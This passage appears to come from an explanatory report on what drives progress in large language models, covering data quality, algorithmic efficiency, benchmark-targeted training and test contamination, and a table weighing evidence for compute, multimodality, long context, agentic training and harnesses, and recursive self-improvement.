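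Here too, the gains overlap. Multiplying them gives a 44-fold gain, but Patel and Han's combined rate of 1.57-fold a year comes to only about 15-fold over six years. The result also depends on the test. Training on the Pile, which includes research papers, computer code and legal opinions, gave worse results than training on an earlier collection of web pages linked from Reddit. Patel and Han suggest that the papers, code and opinions helped little with everyday multiple-choice questions in English.

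Patel and Han's result is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues'. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict a fixed kind of text, so choosing better text couldn't improve the result. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations per model, too few to show the full value of methods that help more at larger scales. They also note that many new methods make large training runs possible, a benefit that a small experiment can't measure. Larger models may need less careful data selection because they can learn from more of the data.

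Nanochat, a small open model that matches the 2019 model GPT-2 at about one six-hundredth of the training cost, also combines better data with better methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, software tuned to the hardware for 2.5, and better data for 8. These are one non-specialist's guesses, chosen to multiply to 600, but they make it plausible that data was the largest single factor.

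### Training for the test

Companies choose data and RL tasks partly to improve scores on the benchmarks used to measure progress. Some measured progress might therefore come from training on similar questions rather than from general improvement. Millidge compares this to two equally talented students, one of whom has prepared for the exam since birth. On this view, Qwen3 has no general advantage over Llama 2, which would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008.

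Zhang and colleagues examined a narrower problem, whether test questions had leaked into training data. They used scores on MATH-500, an older mathematics test, to predict scores on the AIME 2025 competition. If the AIME questions had leaked, models released after the competition should have done better than predicted. They did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15, with 90 models). This method can't detect training on competition mathematics in general, because such training would raise both scores.

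Progress sped up in mathematics and programming but not on WeirdML. This could be due to targeted training, or to RL making models much better at work that a program can check. The two explanations predict different results on unfamiliar problems of the same kind. OpenAI's 2026 proofs of open mathematical problems are strong evidence of real ability, since no training set contained the answers. The evidence for office work is weaker. Epoch AI guesses in its essay that targeting should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models generalise to some extent.

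### Evidence for each pathway

Efficiency estimates provide little information about the four pathways. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the methods behind longer context windows as very important but finds no figure for them. It lists RL, multimodality and tools among changes that can't really be expressed as efficiency. The table therefore uses a different kind of evidence for each pathway.

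| Source of progress | Best evidence | Type | Approximate size | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Mertens and colleagues' 809 models | Observational | 80–90% of frontier differences up to March 2025, perhaps less | Excludes reasoning models |
| Multimodal | Wu and colleagues' paired models, trained with and without pictures | Controlled, small models | No clear gain on text in general; up to 4 points on spatial problems | Variation between training runs |
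| Long context and memory | Li and colleagues' agents, with and without compaction | Controlled, open models | 4 points worse to 4 points better on SWE-bench Verified | Compaction also lets the agent use more tokens |
| Agentic: training | Epoch AI's comparison of reasoning and other models | Observational | 14 ECI points a year against 6 | RL, longer reasoning and inference compute arrived together; benchmark-targeted training |
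| Agentic: harness | METR's comparison of its own and commercial harnesses | Controlled, 2025 models | No clear difference | Wide margins of error; tasks without a user |
| Recursive self-improvement | METR's assessment of Anthropic | Observational, with company data | Progress about twice as fast, mostly because of AI | Large-scale RL arrived at about the same time; redacted evidence |

The sizes are in different units, so they can't be added together. They also overlap, because AI contributes to progress by improving the sources in the other rows. If an agent finds a better way to filter training text, the gain counts towards recursive self-improvement, but outside researchers would record it as better data. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could easily test improvements of this kind, so the overlap may grow.
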